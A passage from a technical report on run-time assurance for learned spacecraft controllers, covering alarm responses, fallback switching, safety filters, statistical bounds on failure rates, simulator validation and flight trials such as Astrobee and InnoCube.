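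A policy can also cope with dynamics that nobody has identified. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for a simulated two-armed spacecraft to catch a tumbling object and stop its rotation. The policy was not given the object's mass, which varied between 15 and 45 kg. It succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials and also worked across a tenfold range of masses. An expectation model with one fixed mass could have raised alarms during many of these successful captures. An adaptive model would first need time to estimate the mass, a delay that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues criticise in conventional adaptive controllers.

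## What to do when the monitor raises an alarm

While engineers look for the cause of an alarm, any error along the unstable direction keeps growing, so the right response depends on the time left as well as the likely cause. An extra measurement uses almost no resources, but safe mode can stop the mission's observations for days.

### Time and propellant left

A fallback controller is a simpler, better understood controller that takes over when operators no longer trust the learned one. Let $L$ be the largest unstable error from which it can recover, and $e$ the largest error that fits the measurements. If nobody corrects the error, the time left in days is

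$$t_{\text{left}} = 180 \times \frac{\ln(L/e)}{\ln 1500}.$$

An error of 100 km takes 79 days to reach the training cut-off, but a fallback may fail well before then. If simulations show that the fallback recovers only from errors up to 500 km, about 40 days remain. If the error could already be 150 km, that falls to 30 days.

Waiting also uses more propellant. In a one-dimensional model with growth rate $\lambda = \ln 1500 / (180\ \text{days})$, cancelling an unstable error $e$ takes a velocity change of about $2\lambda e$. For an error of 15 km, this gives 14 mm/s, close to the average burn of 13 mm/s in the ten-year simulation.

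| Cycles without correction | Unstable error | Velocity change to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 km | 0.09 m/s |
| 1 | 241 km | 0.23 m/s |
| 2 | 582 km | 0.55 m/s |
| 3 | 1,400 km | 1.3 m/s |

Both figures double every 17 days. After three cycles, a single correction would take more than half the propellant that the policy used in ten years.

After an alarm, a sensible precaution is to hold the policy's next burn until an engineer or a separate program has checked it. Delaying a burn by three days increases the error by only 13%. A burn of the right size in the wrong direction immediately doubles the error, which would take 17 days to happen without a burn.

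### The response ladder

The table lists the responses from cheapest to most expensive, with invented but plausible times.

| Response | Time needed | Main cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take more measurements | 1–3 days | Antenna time | The alarm may be false |
| Forecast the outcome again | Minutes to hours | Computing | The model is still credible |
| Ask the ground | 1–7 days | Staff time | The cause is unclear and there is time to study it |
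| Hand over to the fallback | Until the next burn | Propellant, perhaps observing time | The forecast is poor, or time is short |
| Enter safe mode | Minutes to enter, days to leave | Observations stop | Power, temperature or pointing is at risk |

Radio signals from L2 reach Earth in five seconds, so most of the delay in consulting ground controllers comes from waiting for scheduled antenna time and from the analysis.

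The steps have to fit into the time left. Three days of extra tracking, seven days of analysis and a wait of up to 21.67 days for the next regular burn can add up to almost 32 days. That fits if 40 days are left, but if only 30 are left, operators have to shorten the analysis or bring the burn forward.

When an alarm concerns only the orbit, switching controllers is usually better than entering safe mode. In safe mode, a spacecraft typically points its solar panels at the Sun, switches off equipment it does not need and waits for instructions. This protects its power supply and temperature but does not correct its orbit, and if safe mode also suspends stationkeeping, the orbit error continues to grow. *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, a project summary from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, notes that entering safe mode unnecessarily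 harms mission performance.

### Event-triggered outcome assessment

To decide when to forecast the outcome again, the delivery robot of Conlon and colleagues used an algorithm called Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA). It starts with three steps before the task:

1. The program receives a world model, the task, a target for each outcome and a surprise threshold for each monitored quantity.
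2. It simulates the task from the starting state and stores the predicted distribution of each quantity at every time step.
3. From the same simulations, it calculates its confidence that the outcome will be better than the target, as a number between 0 and 1, and reports this to the operator.

It then repeats the following steps during the task:

1. The program receives an observation and retrieves the stored prediction for that time.
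2. It calculates a surprise index for each quantity and takes the lowest.
3. If the lowest index is above the threshold, it waits for the next observation.
4. Otherwise, it simulates the rest of the task from the observed state, replaces the stored predictions, and reports a new confidence value.

For a halo orbit, the targets might be to end every cycle within 100 km of the reference orbit and to use less than 5 m/s of delta-v a year. When operators replace the stored predictions, the new ones start from the drifted state. If the simulation reproduces the policy's fault, later measurements will match the new predictions and the alarms will stop. Operators should therefore check the new confidence value and not assume that the controller has recovered because the alarms have stopped.

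The simulated robot had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could break it, and dust zones made its movements less predictable. Each method attempted 100 deliveries with fixed obstacles and 100 in which the obstacles changed at step 10 without the robot's knowledge. With changing obstacles, ET-GOA with a threshold of 0.05 beat both the single forecast at the start and a random choice of destination (p ≤ 0.0001 for both). The robot's sensor covered a radius of ten squares, so an alarm could come before the robot reached a new crater, whereas a stationkeeping monitor that relies on position and velocity has no comparable view of what lies ahead.

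The result also depends on a favourable world model, which used the same rules of motion as the simulated environment. Only its map of the obstacles could be out of date, and the robot's sensor could correct that. The experiment therefore shows that a new forecast helps when the agent's information is old, but it does not test a forecast based on the wrong physics.

The alarm may have been raised because the forecast's physics model is wrong. If a thruster is weak and the forecast assumes a healthy one, the new confidence value will be too high. It is safer to make a forecast for each explanation the diagnosis has not ruled out. Suppose the chance of success is 98% if sunlight pressure is stronger than expected and 40% if a thruster is failing. If the two explanations are equally likely, the overall chance is 69%, but the operator should also prepare for the worse case.

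Later work moved to real robots. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* calls the surprise check "Model Quality Assessment" and applies the method to changes in how much control a robot has. According to the project page *Quantifying and communicating in situ changes to robot competency*, the researchers also validated it on an uncrewed ground vehicle. A second page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, describes a study in which 21 people worked with a ground robot that updated its self-assessment while exploring. The study examined whether the updates helped people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks, but the page lists no results. Unlike a spacecraft near L2, a ground robot can stop while it waits for a new forecast.

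### Run time assurance by switching

The oldest form of run time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. A high-performance controller normally runs the system. When the system approaches the edge of its safe region, a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller.

The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still recover. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, split this requirement into two properties that a computer can try to prove: that the decision module checks often enough, and that the system returns to low risk within a set time.

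Suppose the module checks once per 21.67-day cycle and the fallback can recover from an error of 500 km. An uncorrected error grows 2.4-fold before the next check, so the module has to switch to the fallback when the error reaches 207 km. If the policy might also make a full-sized burn in the wrong direction, the switching threshold falls to 104 km. The stationkeeping requirement's 100 km limit would leave almost no margin.

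*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) bases its safety guarantee for robots on the recovery controller. The guarantee holds only while a certified switch to that controller remains possible, but it does not require an accurate model of the main controller's behaviour. This is useful when the main controller is a neural network, which is much harder to verify than a conventional fallback.

Requiring very fast recovery can make a backup controller unusable. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents backup controllers with fixed recovery deadlines. For a simulated aircraft, deadlines of 1 and 2.5 seconds both worked. For an inverted pendulum, deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds worked, but with a 1-second deadline the controllers were safe in too small a region to be usable.

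### Run time assurance by filtering

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes a satellite programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) in which a neural network proposes actions. A filter checks every action and changes it only as much as necessary. A human supervises without having to approve each action.

The filters in AFRL's tests use control barrier functions. Such a function, $h(x)$, is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires

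$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ under command $u$, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The safety margin can shrink quickly when it is large, but it can't shrink at all once it reaches zero. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter selects the one closest to the controller's request.

One of AFRL's limits holds the speed along each axis to 1 m/s, which gives $h = 1 - v^2$. For a positive speed $v$, the acceleration $a$ must then satisfy

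$$a \le \frac{\gamma(1-v^2)}{2v}.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 per second and the network outputs a command of 0.05 m/s². At 0.5 m/s the filter allows up to 0.075 m/s², so the command passes unchanged. At 0.9 m/s the filter reduces it to 0.011 m/s², and at 1 m/s to zero.

Filters for spacecraft can now enforce several limits at once. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (2026) simulated a spacecraft with a robotic arm approaching a tumbling target. The filters kept the spacecraft within all its limits as it moved, turned and used the arm, even when the original commands would have broken those limits.

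A related technique, called a shield, blocks actions that could lead to unsafe states. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) tested one on a simulated Earth-observing satellite. All 1,000 flights stayed safe with the shield, while every flight without it failed before completing ten orbits. This result doesn't guarantee safety, because the method could prove the safety requirement for only 59.6% of the states in its simplified model. For 20.4%, it found no action that guaranteed safety.

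### Safe but off course

A spacecraft can stay within every safety limit and still fail to track its orbit. Suppose a filter's only limit is 2,499 km, and a faulty policy stops commanding burns when the unstable error is 100 km. The spacecraft stays within the limit for three cycles, so the filter does not intervene during that time.

By then the error is 1,400 km, and the filter predicts that it will reach about 3,400 km after another cycle without a burn. The filter therefore commands the smallest burn that keeps the spacecraft inside the limit, about 0.34 m/s, and the cycle ends with an error of 2,499 km. Holding the spacecraft there then takes about 1.4 m/s per cycle, or 23 m/s a year. The spacecraft stays inside the filter's limit, but its error is 25 times what the requirement allows and it uses more than four times the propellant goal.

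A tighter limit of 100 km would prevent most of the drift, but it would not protect the propellant budget, so the filter also needs a mission-level check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds one to a simulated car that must reach checkpoints, avoid forbidden areas and stay within a fuel budget. The monitor predicts where each command will lead and rejects any that would leave the car unable to finish its mission.

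Across 108 runs with faulty commands, the mission-level monitor raised the success rate from 0.44 to 0.73. A conventional Simplex system stayed at 0.44 and detected none of the mission failures, because the bad routes involved no collision. The mission-level monitor still missed many failures, with a detection rate of 0.59. A spacecraft version could reject a burn that would leave too little propellant for the rest of the mission.

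Sometimes the required path conflicts with the safety limit. *SafeSpace* (2026) commanded a simulated satellite to follow a path that repeatedly left the safe set. A correctly working filter has to cause tracking errors on such a path, and a competence monitor that receives no data about the filter's interventions may attribute those errors to the policy.

### The AFRL flight tests

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested learned controllers and filters with small quadrotors in a cage. The quadrotors flew scaled-down spacecraft trajectories, and the task was to circle another spacecraft and inspect 99 points on its surface.

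In one test, the filter often intervened to enforce speed limits. The spacecraft kept to the limits and used 10 m/s less velocity change than without the filter, but it did not inspect every point. Safety again conflicted with task performance, although here the filter saved propellant.

Another test used a simple controller designed to steer towards a collision. With exact simulated measurements, the filter stopped the simulated spacecraft at the required distance of 10 m. With measurements of the real quadrotor, both the simulated spacecraft and the quadrotor crossed into the unsafe region, then settled around the boundary instead of continuing towards the target. To remedy this, Dunlap and colleagues suggest barrier functions that allow for disturbances.

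*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this approach to errors in the estimated state. In one example, the method limits a spacecraft's rotation rate using readings from a noisy gyroscope. The guarantee assumes that the noise never exceeds a known bound, so it would not cover a failed sensor with a larger error.

Limits can also conflict. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, combine nine limits on position, velocity, attitude, temperature and power. If no command satisfies all of them, slack variables let the filter break some at a penalty. They recommend a penalty weight of zero for limits that must hold, but in the printed formula a zero weight removes the penalty for breaking a limit. An engineer who uses that formula should omit the slack variables for limits that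 must hold.

### Run times on space processors

Radiation-tolerant processors are usually slower than ordinary ones. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports how long networks and filters take to run on three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant processor, the Unibap iX10. The network had two layers of 256 units each. The table gives results for the iX10, where "typical" is the average of the middle half of the runs.

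| Program | Typical time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.02–0.03 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Explicit filter, with a safe region calculated in advance | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Implicit filter, which simulates a backup manoeuvre in 1-second steps | 5.4–5.6 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Discrete filter, which checks the predicted next state | 4–15 ms | 60,000 ms |

The discrete filter uses a nonlinear solver, which sometimes failed to find a solution within the researchers' 60-second limit. In the inspection task, a controller needs to run about ten times a second, so each decision must take no more than about 100 ms. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every arrangement except the discrete filter meets this requirement.

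The results for the commercial boards include two exceptions. The explicit filter once took 148 ms on one board, and an implicit filter once took 543 ms on another. Both delays occurred with random commands and starting states that could lie outside the safe region, where a filter matters most. The commercial boards ran Python and the iX10 ran C++, so the times are not a fair comparison of the hardware.

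A stationkeeping policy acts only every few weeks, so even a 60-second delay would be harmless. The discrete filter is also the closest match to near-instant burns separated by long coasts, so its main drawback in the inspection task matters little here. The software still needs a safe default when the solver finds no answer.

### AMPLE-GNC and the safe-hold that could not release

A fallback can also take over too readily. Shojaei (2026) tested this in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, a June preprint, using a simulated guidance and control system called AMPLE-GNC. A small language model translates spoken-style instructions into a formal plan, a verifier screens the plan, and a learned controller flies the spacecraft. A runtime shield constrains all three with nine logical rules, and an automated proof tool verified that the shield's predictor is sound.

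In 84% of cases, the language model produced actions that the planner could execute. It had more trouble with new phrasing, where 38% of its translations were exactly right. Further training on more varied phrasing raised this to 48%.

The controller infers actuator faults during flight and compensates for them. Within the range of faults used in training, it recovered from 97.8% of cases in which an actuator pushed the wrong way and 94.4% of cases in which an actuator pushed with the wrong strength. Neither a standard feedback controller with no knowledge of the faults nor a network trained from scratch recovered from any of these cases. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the wrong-strength cases. Sensor noise made little difference over the range tested.

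Faults outside the training range were harder to recover from. A retrained version recovered from 57–67% of them. Training on four times as much data from the familiar range made the results worse. Shojaei concludes that the variety of faults in training matters more than the amount of data.

The original shield used a latching safe-hold, which cannot release once engaged, and it suppressed the learned controller although the controller could recover. An adaptive controller probably looks unsafe at first because it must observe how the spacecraft responds to a faulty actuator before it can compensate. Shojaei replaced the latch with a recovery deadline and a rule that accounts for adaptation. This kept the controller 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases in which the controller did not recover.

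Split conformal calibration sets the deadline, using the same ranking method as a conformal alarm limit. An engineer could simulate 99 successful recoveries and sort them by duration. With a permitted error of 5%, the deadline is the 95th-shortest time, so a new recovery of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of being cut short. The guarantee would not apply to unfamiliar faults, which may take longer to recover from.

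A calibrated deadline can still be too late for an unstable orbit. If the 95th-shortest recovery takes two manoeuvre cycles, or 43 days, and only 40 days remain, the operator has to set an earlier deadline, even though it will interrupt more recoveries that would have succeeded.

This is promising evidence against permanent latches, but it comes from one author's simulations of a different control problem. It does not establish a suitable deadline for halo-orbit stationkeeping, where the orbital error also grows during a safe-hold.

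### Faults that the fallback shares

A second copy of the policy is a poor fallback because it will make the same mistakes. *GURU* cites experience with digital equipment in nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use systems with different designs. But different software does not help if both controllers use the same faulty sensor.

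Suppose every reading along the unstable direction is 50 km too high and the fallback tries to correct the full error in each cycle. If errors grow 2.4-fold per cycle, the spacecraft settles at a true offset of −120 km while the sensor reads −70 km. The spacecraft is then outside the 100 km limit, but the readings are within it. A policy that responds the same way would settle at the same offset, so handing control to the fallback would not help. In the one-dimensional model, the constant corrections use about 1.1 m/s a year, five times the policy's normal consumption, so propellant use is a useful warning sign.

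| Cause of the alarm | Does a handover help? |
|---|---|
| Corrupted or badly trained policy | Yes, if the fallback uses different software |
| Sensor offset | Only if the fallback uses another sensor |
| Weak thruster | Only if the fallback uses other thrusters or allows for the lost thrust |
| Wrong sunlight pressure that the policy already corrects | No, the expectation model needs an update |

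A good fallback for this mission would be a conventional optimiser on the ground that uses radio tracking from Earth, because it would not depend on the onboard navigation sensor or the policy's software. It could still use the same wrong gravity model, so engineers should check its predictions against recent flight data before sending a burn command. JPL notes that fault-protection systems are traditionally designed to tolerate only one fault at a time. A bad sensor combined with a bad policy would exceed that limit.

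### Handing control back

In some systems, such as the one in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the backup controller stays in charge permanently once it has brought the system back to safety. This is easy to verify and prevents rapid switching between controllers, but a false alarm would disable the learned controller for the rest of the mission.

A handover that operators can reverse needs conditions that are stricter than the absence of an alarm. For the halo orbit, they might be:

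- Engineers have identified the cause and repaired it or allowed for it.
- The spacecraft has ended two cycles in a row within 40 km of its reference, according to an independent position estimate.
- The policy's inputs, including its count of remaining manoeuvres, are correct and within the training range.
- The policy's proposed burns have passed simulation checks while the fallback was flying.
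- Enough time and propellant remain for the fallback to take over again.

The 40 km limit is well below the 100 km limit for taking control away, which prevents the two controllers from switching every time a reading crosses a single threshold. It isn't too strict either, since about 96% of readings would fall within 40 km in the earlier one-dimensional example with full correction.

Engineers should judge a proposed burn by where the spacecraft would end up and how much propellant it would take, because two good controllers can choose different burns. They should also reset the surprise index after the recovery, so that the old excursion does not trigger another handover.

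When the policy first regains control, it can be limited to one burn. The filter checks the command before the thrusters fire, and ground tracking measures the result. If the spacecraft responds as predicted, the policy keeps control for the next cycle. Otherwise, the fallback controller still has time to correct the error.

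## What can be established before deployment

Before operators give a learned policy control of a spacecraft, they want to know how likely it is to fail without triggering an alarm. Ground tests don't measure this directly, but they can support two narrower claims, one about how well the policy performs and one about how well the monitor detects faults. Operators have to infer the risk in flight from these claims.

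| Claim | What it states | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The policy meets the requirement in simulation | Many independent simulated flights, scored against the requirement and not the reward |
| Detection | The monitor detects the faults that engineers inject | Live fault injection, with matching clean flights |
| Flight | Undetected failures will be rare in real flight | Both of these tests, plus fault rates for the hardware, flight data that support the simulator, and tests of the fallback |

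Before an Astrobee policy flew on the space station, Stewart and colleagues tested it on ten sets of 10,000 simulated goals. It reached them, to within 10 cm and 20 degrees, in 92% of cases, with a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points between sets. The tests used the simulator in which the policy had trained, so this precision applies only to that simulator.

Success in both tests does not establish the flight claim, because both tests can omit the same fault. If neither includes a constant sensor offset, the policy can pass every simulated flight and the monitor can detect every injected fault. In flight, the 50 km offset discussed earlier would take the spacecraft outside its 100 km limit while the readings stayed within that limit, so a monitor that compared the readings with the path would raise no alarm.

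### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a policy completes $n$ independent runs without a failure. If its true failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With any higher failure probability, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one failure.

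| Test result | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 50 injected faults, all detected | 5.8% missed |
| 50 injected faults, one missed | 9.1% missed |
| 100 runs, no failures | 3.0% failed |
| 100 runs, one failure | 4.7% failed |
| 3,000 runs, no failures | 0.1% failed |
| 3 million runs, no failures | One in a million failed |

The bound applies to a single run, so the bound for the mission depends on how much of the mission each run covers. If each of the 100 runs covers one revolution, the result is compatible with a 45% chance of failure over the twenty revolutions of a ten-year mission. If each run simulates the whole mission, the bound for the mission is 3%.

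Computing power is less of an obstacle than it may appear from these numbers. Bonasera and colleagues ran five million training steps in the ephemeris model in 36 hours. At that speed, three million flights of one revolution each would take about a week, but three million ten-year flights would take more than five months.

The formula also holds only if the engineers chose the policy before the test. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true failure probability of 5%, and choose one that passes all 100 test runs. Each version has a 0.6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 11%. The chosen version therefore needs a fresh set of runs, and it needs another set after any change to its software.

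### Multiplying the two bounds

The chance of an undetected failure is the chance of a failure times the chance that the monitor misses it:

$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{failure}).$$

After 100 clean runs and 50 detected faults with none missed, the 95% upper confidence bounds are 3.0% for the controller's failure rate and 5.8% for the monitor's miss rate. Even if multiplying them is justified, the result of 0.17% needs a correction, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low and we can be only 90% confident that both hold. Reaching 95% confidence overall requires 97.5% confidence in each bound, which raises the bounds to 3.6% and 7.1% and their product to 0.26%. If that figure applies to one revolution, it becomes about 5% over ten years.

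The multiplication also depends on several assumptions:

- The simulated flights are a fair sample of the conditions that the spacecraft will meet.
- Both tests concern the same kinds of failure.
- The injected faults resemble real failures in type, size and frequency.
- Each alarm comes early enough for the fallback to recover, and the fallback works.

Usually the tests do not concern the same kinds of failure. Flights without injected faults show how often the policy fails on a healthy spacecraft, while fault injection shows how often the monitor misses a problem on a faulty one. A more careful sum keeps them apart:

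$$P(\text{undetected failure}) \approx p_0 m_0 + \sum_i f_i\,c_i\,m_i.$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance of failure on a healthy spacecraft, and $m_0$ is the chance that the monitor misses it. For each kind of fault $i$, $f_i$ is the chance that it occurs, $c_i$ the chance that it makes the flight fail, and $m_i$ the chance of a miss. The fault rates $f_i$ have to come from hardware records, and $c_i$ from simulated flights with faults.

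The 100 clean runs contained no failures for the monitor to detect, so they provide no information about $m_0$. A cautious engineer therefore sets $m_0$ to 1. The healthy-spacecraft term alone is then up to 3.0%, about 17 times the earlier product.

The resemblance between injected and real faults matters most. Suppose the monitor detects all 50 injected faults, but all of them are missed burns, and half the failures in flight come from a sensor offset that it can't detect. At least half the failures in flight then go undetected. If the probability of failure is 3% per run, the probability of an undetected failure is at least 1.5% per run. Testing more kinds of fault helps, but each kind needs its own sample. If 50 detected faults are spread evenly over five kinds, the upper bound on the miss rate is 26% for each kind.

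### The shared-model problem

Let $f$ be the modelled dynamics and $g$ the effect of a force that the model leaves out. In flight, the next state is

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k) + g(x_k) + w_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the manoeuvre and $w_k$ a random disturbance. If the test simulator and the monitor both use $f$, a simulated measurement differs from its prediction only because of random errors. The missing force appears nowhere in the calculation. The monitor therefore stays silent in the test whether $g$ is zero or large enough to end the mission. A policy that also trained on $f$ will look competent in the same test.

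The monitor may still detect the missing force in flight, because real measurements include its effect. But its false-alarm rate will no longer match the simulated one. Suppose unmodelled sunlight pressure moves the spacecraft 18 km per cycle, and the prediction has a standard deviation of 19 km. A check along that axis with a 5% false-alarm rate in simulation would raise an alarm about 16% of the time in flight, even if the policy were correcting the drift well.

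The surprise-index experiments were run entirely in simulation, so they leave this problem open. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, give a clear example from aviation, a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centre line. They trained the network on images from the X-Plane flight simulator and used the same simulator to study limits for the monitor. With a limit of 40 feet, about half the simulated runs passed. If X-Plane reproduces a runway's lighting badly, both the network's training and the choice of limit could be wrong.

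More runs in the same simulator do not solve the problem. A cautious bound on the chance of failure in flight is

$$P(\text{failure in flight}) \le P(\text{failure in simulation}) + P(\text{simulator wrong in a way that matters}).$$

If engineers estimate the second probability at 1%, the total is 4% after 100 clean runs, 1.1% after 3,000, and 1% after three million. Beyond a few thousand runs, checking the simulator is a better use of time. The 1% is a judgement, though, and flight data are the best way to improve it.

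### Independent simulators and failure searches

A second simulator can expose errors in the first if its developers made different choices. The US Naval Research Laboratory team trained its Astrobee policy in NVIDIA's simulator and then tested it in NASA's, where the policy undocked the robot with noticeably more orientation error than the standard controller. The simulators were not fully independent, because the team exported its model of the robot, including the robot's mass, from NASA's simulator (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*). An error in that model would have affected both sets of results. For a halo orbit, the second simulator should have its own code and its own models of gravity, sunlight pressure and the thrusters.

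Random runs are also inefficient at finding rare failures. Suppose a policy fails only when the disturbance in one direction exceeds four standard deviations, which happens in about 1 in 32,000 runs. Engineers would need about 95,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A failure search instead chooses disturbances that make failure more likely. If the engineers draw them from a bell curve centred on four standard deviations, about half the runs fail.

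To recover the real probability, they give each failed run the weight

$$w(z) = e^{8-4z},$$

where $z$ is the disturbance in standard deviations. The weight is the probability density of that disturbance under the original curve divided by its density under the shifted one. Adding up the weights and dividing by the total number of runs gives an estimate of the true failure probability. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 7% of the answer. The search also produces about 500 failures, which the engineers can use to measure how often the monitor misses a failure on a healthy spacecraft.

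This calculation requires the true distribution of the disturbances. Engineers typically do not know this distribution, according to the AI4GNC Consortium's *Artificial intelligence techniques for GNC design, implementation, and verification* (2022), a guidance, navigation and control study for the European Space Agency (ESA). The study also warns that random simulations cannot guarantee coverage of all conditions, because a small change in a network's input can completely change its output.

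He et al. search without such weights. Their program builds a statistical model of earlier results and uses it to pick new test conditions near the boundary between success and failure. The results show where failures begin, but the share of failed tests is not a failure rate, because the program selects difficult cases.

### Formal verification of small closed loops

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every state in a region, whereas simulation samples only some of them. The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) programme worked with researchers at Stanford to apply it to a docking network. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) report in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* that the team proved that, in two dimensions, a spacecraft starting anywhere in a bounded region would eventually dock and would never do so above a safe speed.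 They note that current methods work only for systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics.

The one-dimensional halo-orbit example shows what such a proof involves. Let errors grow by a factor of 2.4 per cycle, and let the policy make two-thirds of the full correction, so that 0.8 of the old error remains. Suppose the sensor error never exceeds 5 km, and other disturbances never add more than 5 km per cycle. If the spacecraft starts within $E$ of its path, its error at the end of the cycle is at most

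$$0.8E + 1.6\times 5 + 5.$$

For $E = 65$ km, the bound at the end of a cycle is also exactly 65 km. A spacecraft that starts within 65 km of its path therefore ends every cycle within 65 km for as long as the assumptions hold, a guarantee that no number of simulated flights can provide.

The proof can still fail if it leaves out a force. If the disturbances can add 18 km per cycle instead of 5 km, the smallest band that works is 130 km, and the proof no longer covers the 100 km requirement. A real policy is also harder to verify because it responds nonlinearly to six state components, the reference and the date. The network that Bonasera and colleagues trained has only 48 hidden units, which should make this easier. The orbit's dynamics are probably harder to handle than the network, because an unstable orbit stretches the set of possible states, and approximations in the calculation widen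 it further.

### Staged tests on hardware

Hardware tests can reveal errors in timing, software interfaces and actuators that a simulator leaves out. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, set out a sequence of such tests. The framework, led by the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, has these stages:

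1. Simple simulations for training, large random samples and failure searches.
2. More realistic simulations, checked against spacecraft data.
3. Tests with the policy on the flight processor and a simulator that responds to its commands.
4. Tests that add real control electronics, sensors or actuators.
5. Physical emulation, in which drones, robot arms or air-bearing platforms reproduce the spacecraft's motion.
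6. Tests in orbit.

Every stage of testing runs in closed loop, so each command affects the next measurement. Conventional spacecraft tests often replay recorded data to a processor. This can confirm that the software runs, but it cannot show whether a slightly wrong command leads to a worse one later.

The researchers applied the framework to a neural network that chose pointing directions for a small satellite. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests, and skipped emulation because the network did not process sensor images. The processor tests revealed two problems that the earlier simulations had not removed: an error in the calculation of the pointing commands, and commands that came too often for the satellite to settle between them.

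These tests were useful for finding errors, but they could not establish a failure rate. Even if all eight hardware tests had succeeded, the failure probability could have been as high as 31%. The team did not inject sensor or actuator faults in the hardware tests, so those tests provided no evidence that such faults would be detected.

A policy that will fly with a safety filter needs to be tested both with and without it. The STARS team found that an agent trained with a filter can come to depend on it and make risky choices that the filter has to correct, unless training penalises the agent each time the filter intervenes. If the policy were tested only with the filter, this weakness could go unnoticed until the filter failed.

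### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the policy runs on the spacecraft and computes manoeuvres, but a conventional controller commands the thrusters. This avoids part of the shared-model problem, because the policy's inputs reflect every real force and sensor error. Engineers can check whether the inputs stay within the training range, compare each proposed burn with the conventional controller's, and count the monitor's false alarms.

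The evidence accumulates slowly because one year contains only about 17 manoeuvre cycles. Even if all 17 proposals are acceptable, the upper bound on the chance of a bad one is still 16%. The cycles are also not fully independent, since they share a spacecraft and season.

Shadow operation also tests the policy only in open loop, because the spacecraft executes the conventional controller's burns. If the policy's proposed burns are always slightly too small, the error they would cause never builds up, and the policy never has to correct it. A year of sensible proposals therefore does not prove that the policy could control the spacecraft alone. The next step could be to let the policy control one cycle at a time, with the same ground checks as after a recovery.

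### Flight trials of learned controllers

On 30 October 2025, the InnoCube satellite made its first turn in orbit under a learned attitude controller. *LeLaR* describes a separate program, called the Safety Cage, that compared telemetry with fixed limits on quantities such as wheel speed and rotation rate. If a value exceeded its limit, the program would switch the controller off and let the satellite drift. Drifting was safe because InnoCube can generate enough solar power while tumbling. An unsupervised experiment could last no more than 15 minutes.

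The team then retrained the network to respect tighter rotation limits, so the October turn did not test the new version. On 17 December, the new version settled within one degree of its target in all seven consecutive turns. It took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulations of the same turns. The satellite's default controller reached the same accuracy in only three of seven turns, but its designers had not aimed for high performance. Even if we treat the turns as independent, seven successes leave an upper bound of 35% on the failure probability.

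The simulator did not include several faults in the reaction wheels. After switch-on, a wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds. On 8 December, one wheel twice stopped responding for several seconds, and the turn took 132 seconds to settle. The limits in the Safety Cage were not suited to detecting this fault, because a wheel that does not respond to a command does not exceed a speed limit. A monitor that compared commands with the satellite's response probably could have detected it. But if the expected responses had come from the same simulator, the monitor might also have raised alarms during successful turns.

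The Astrobee test took place earlier, on 27 May 2025. In about seven minutes on the space station, the learned policy undocked the robot, moved and rotated it, and tried twice to dock it. During the first attempt, the position error exceeded a preset threshold, and the robot automatically switched to its standard controller, which held it in place. An operator ordered another attempt, which succeeded during a loss of signal.

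This is the best flight evidence for monitoring cited here, and the monitor was a simple distance threshold. It also shows the value of a working fallback. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure, but they suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. If they are right, the policy, the threshold and the fallback all relied on the same faulty estimate, and the recovery was partly luck. One failure in eight manoeuvres is compatible with a failure probability of up to 47%, but this is only a rough guide because the manoeuvres varied so much.

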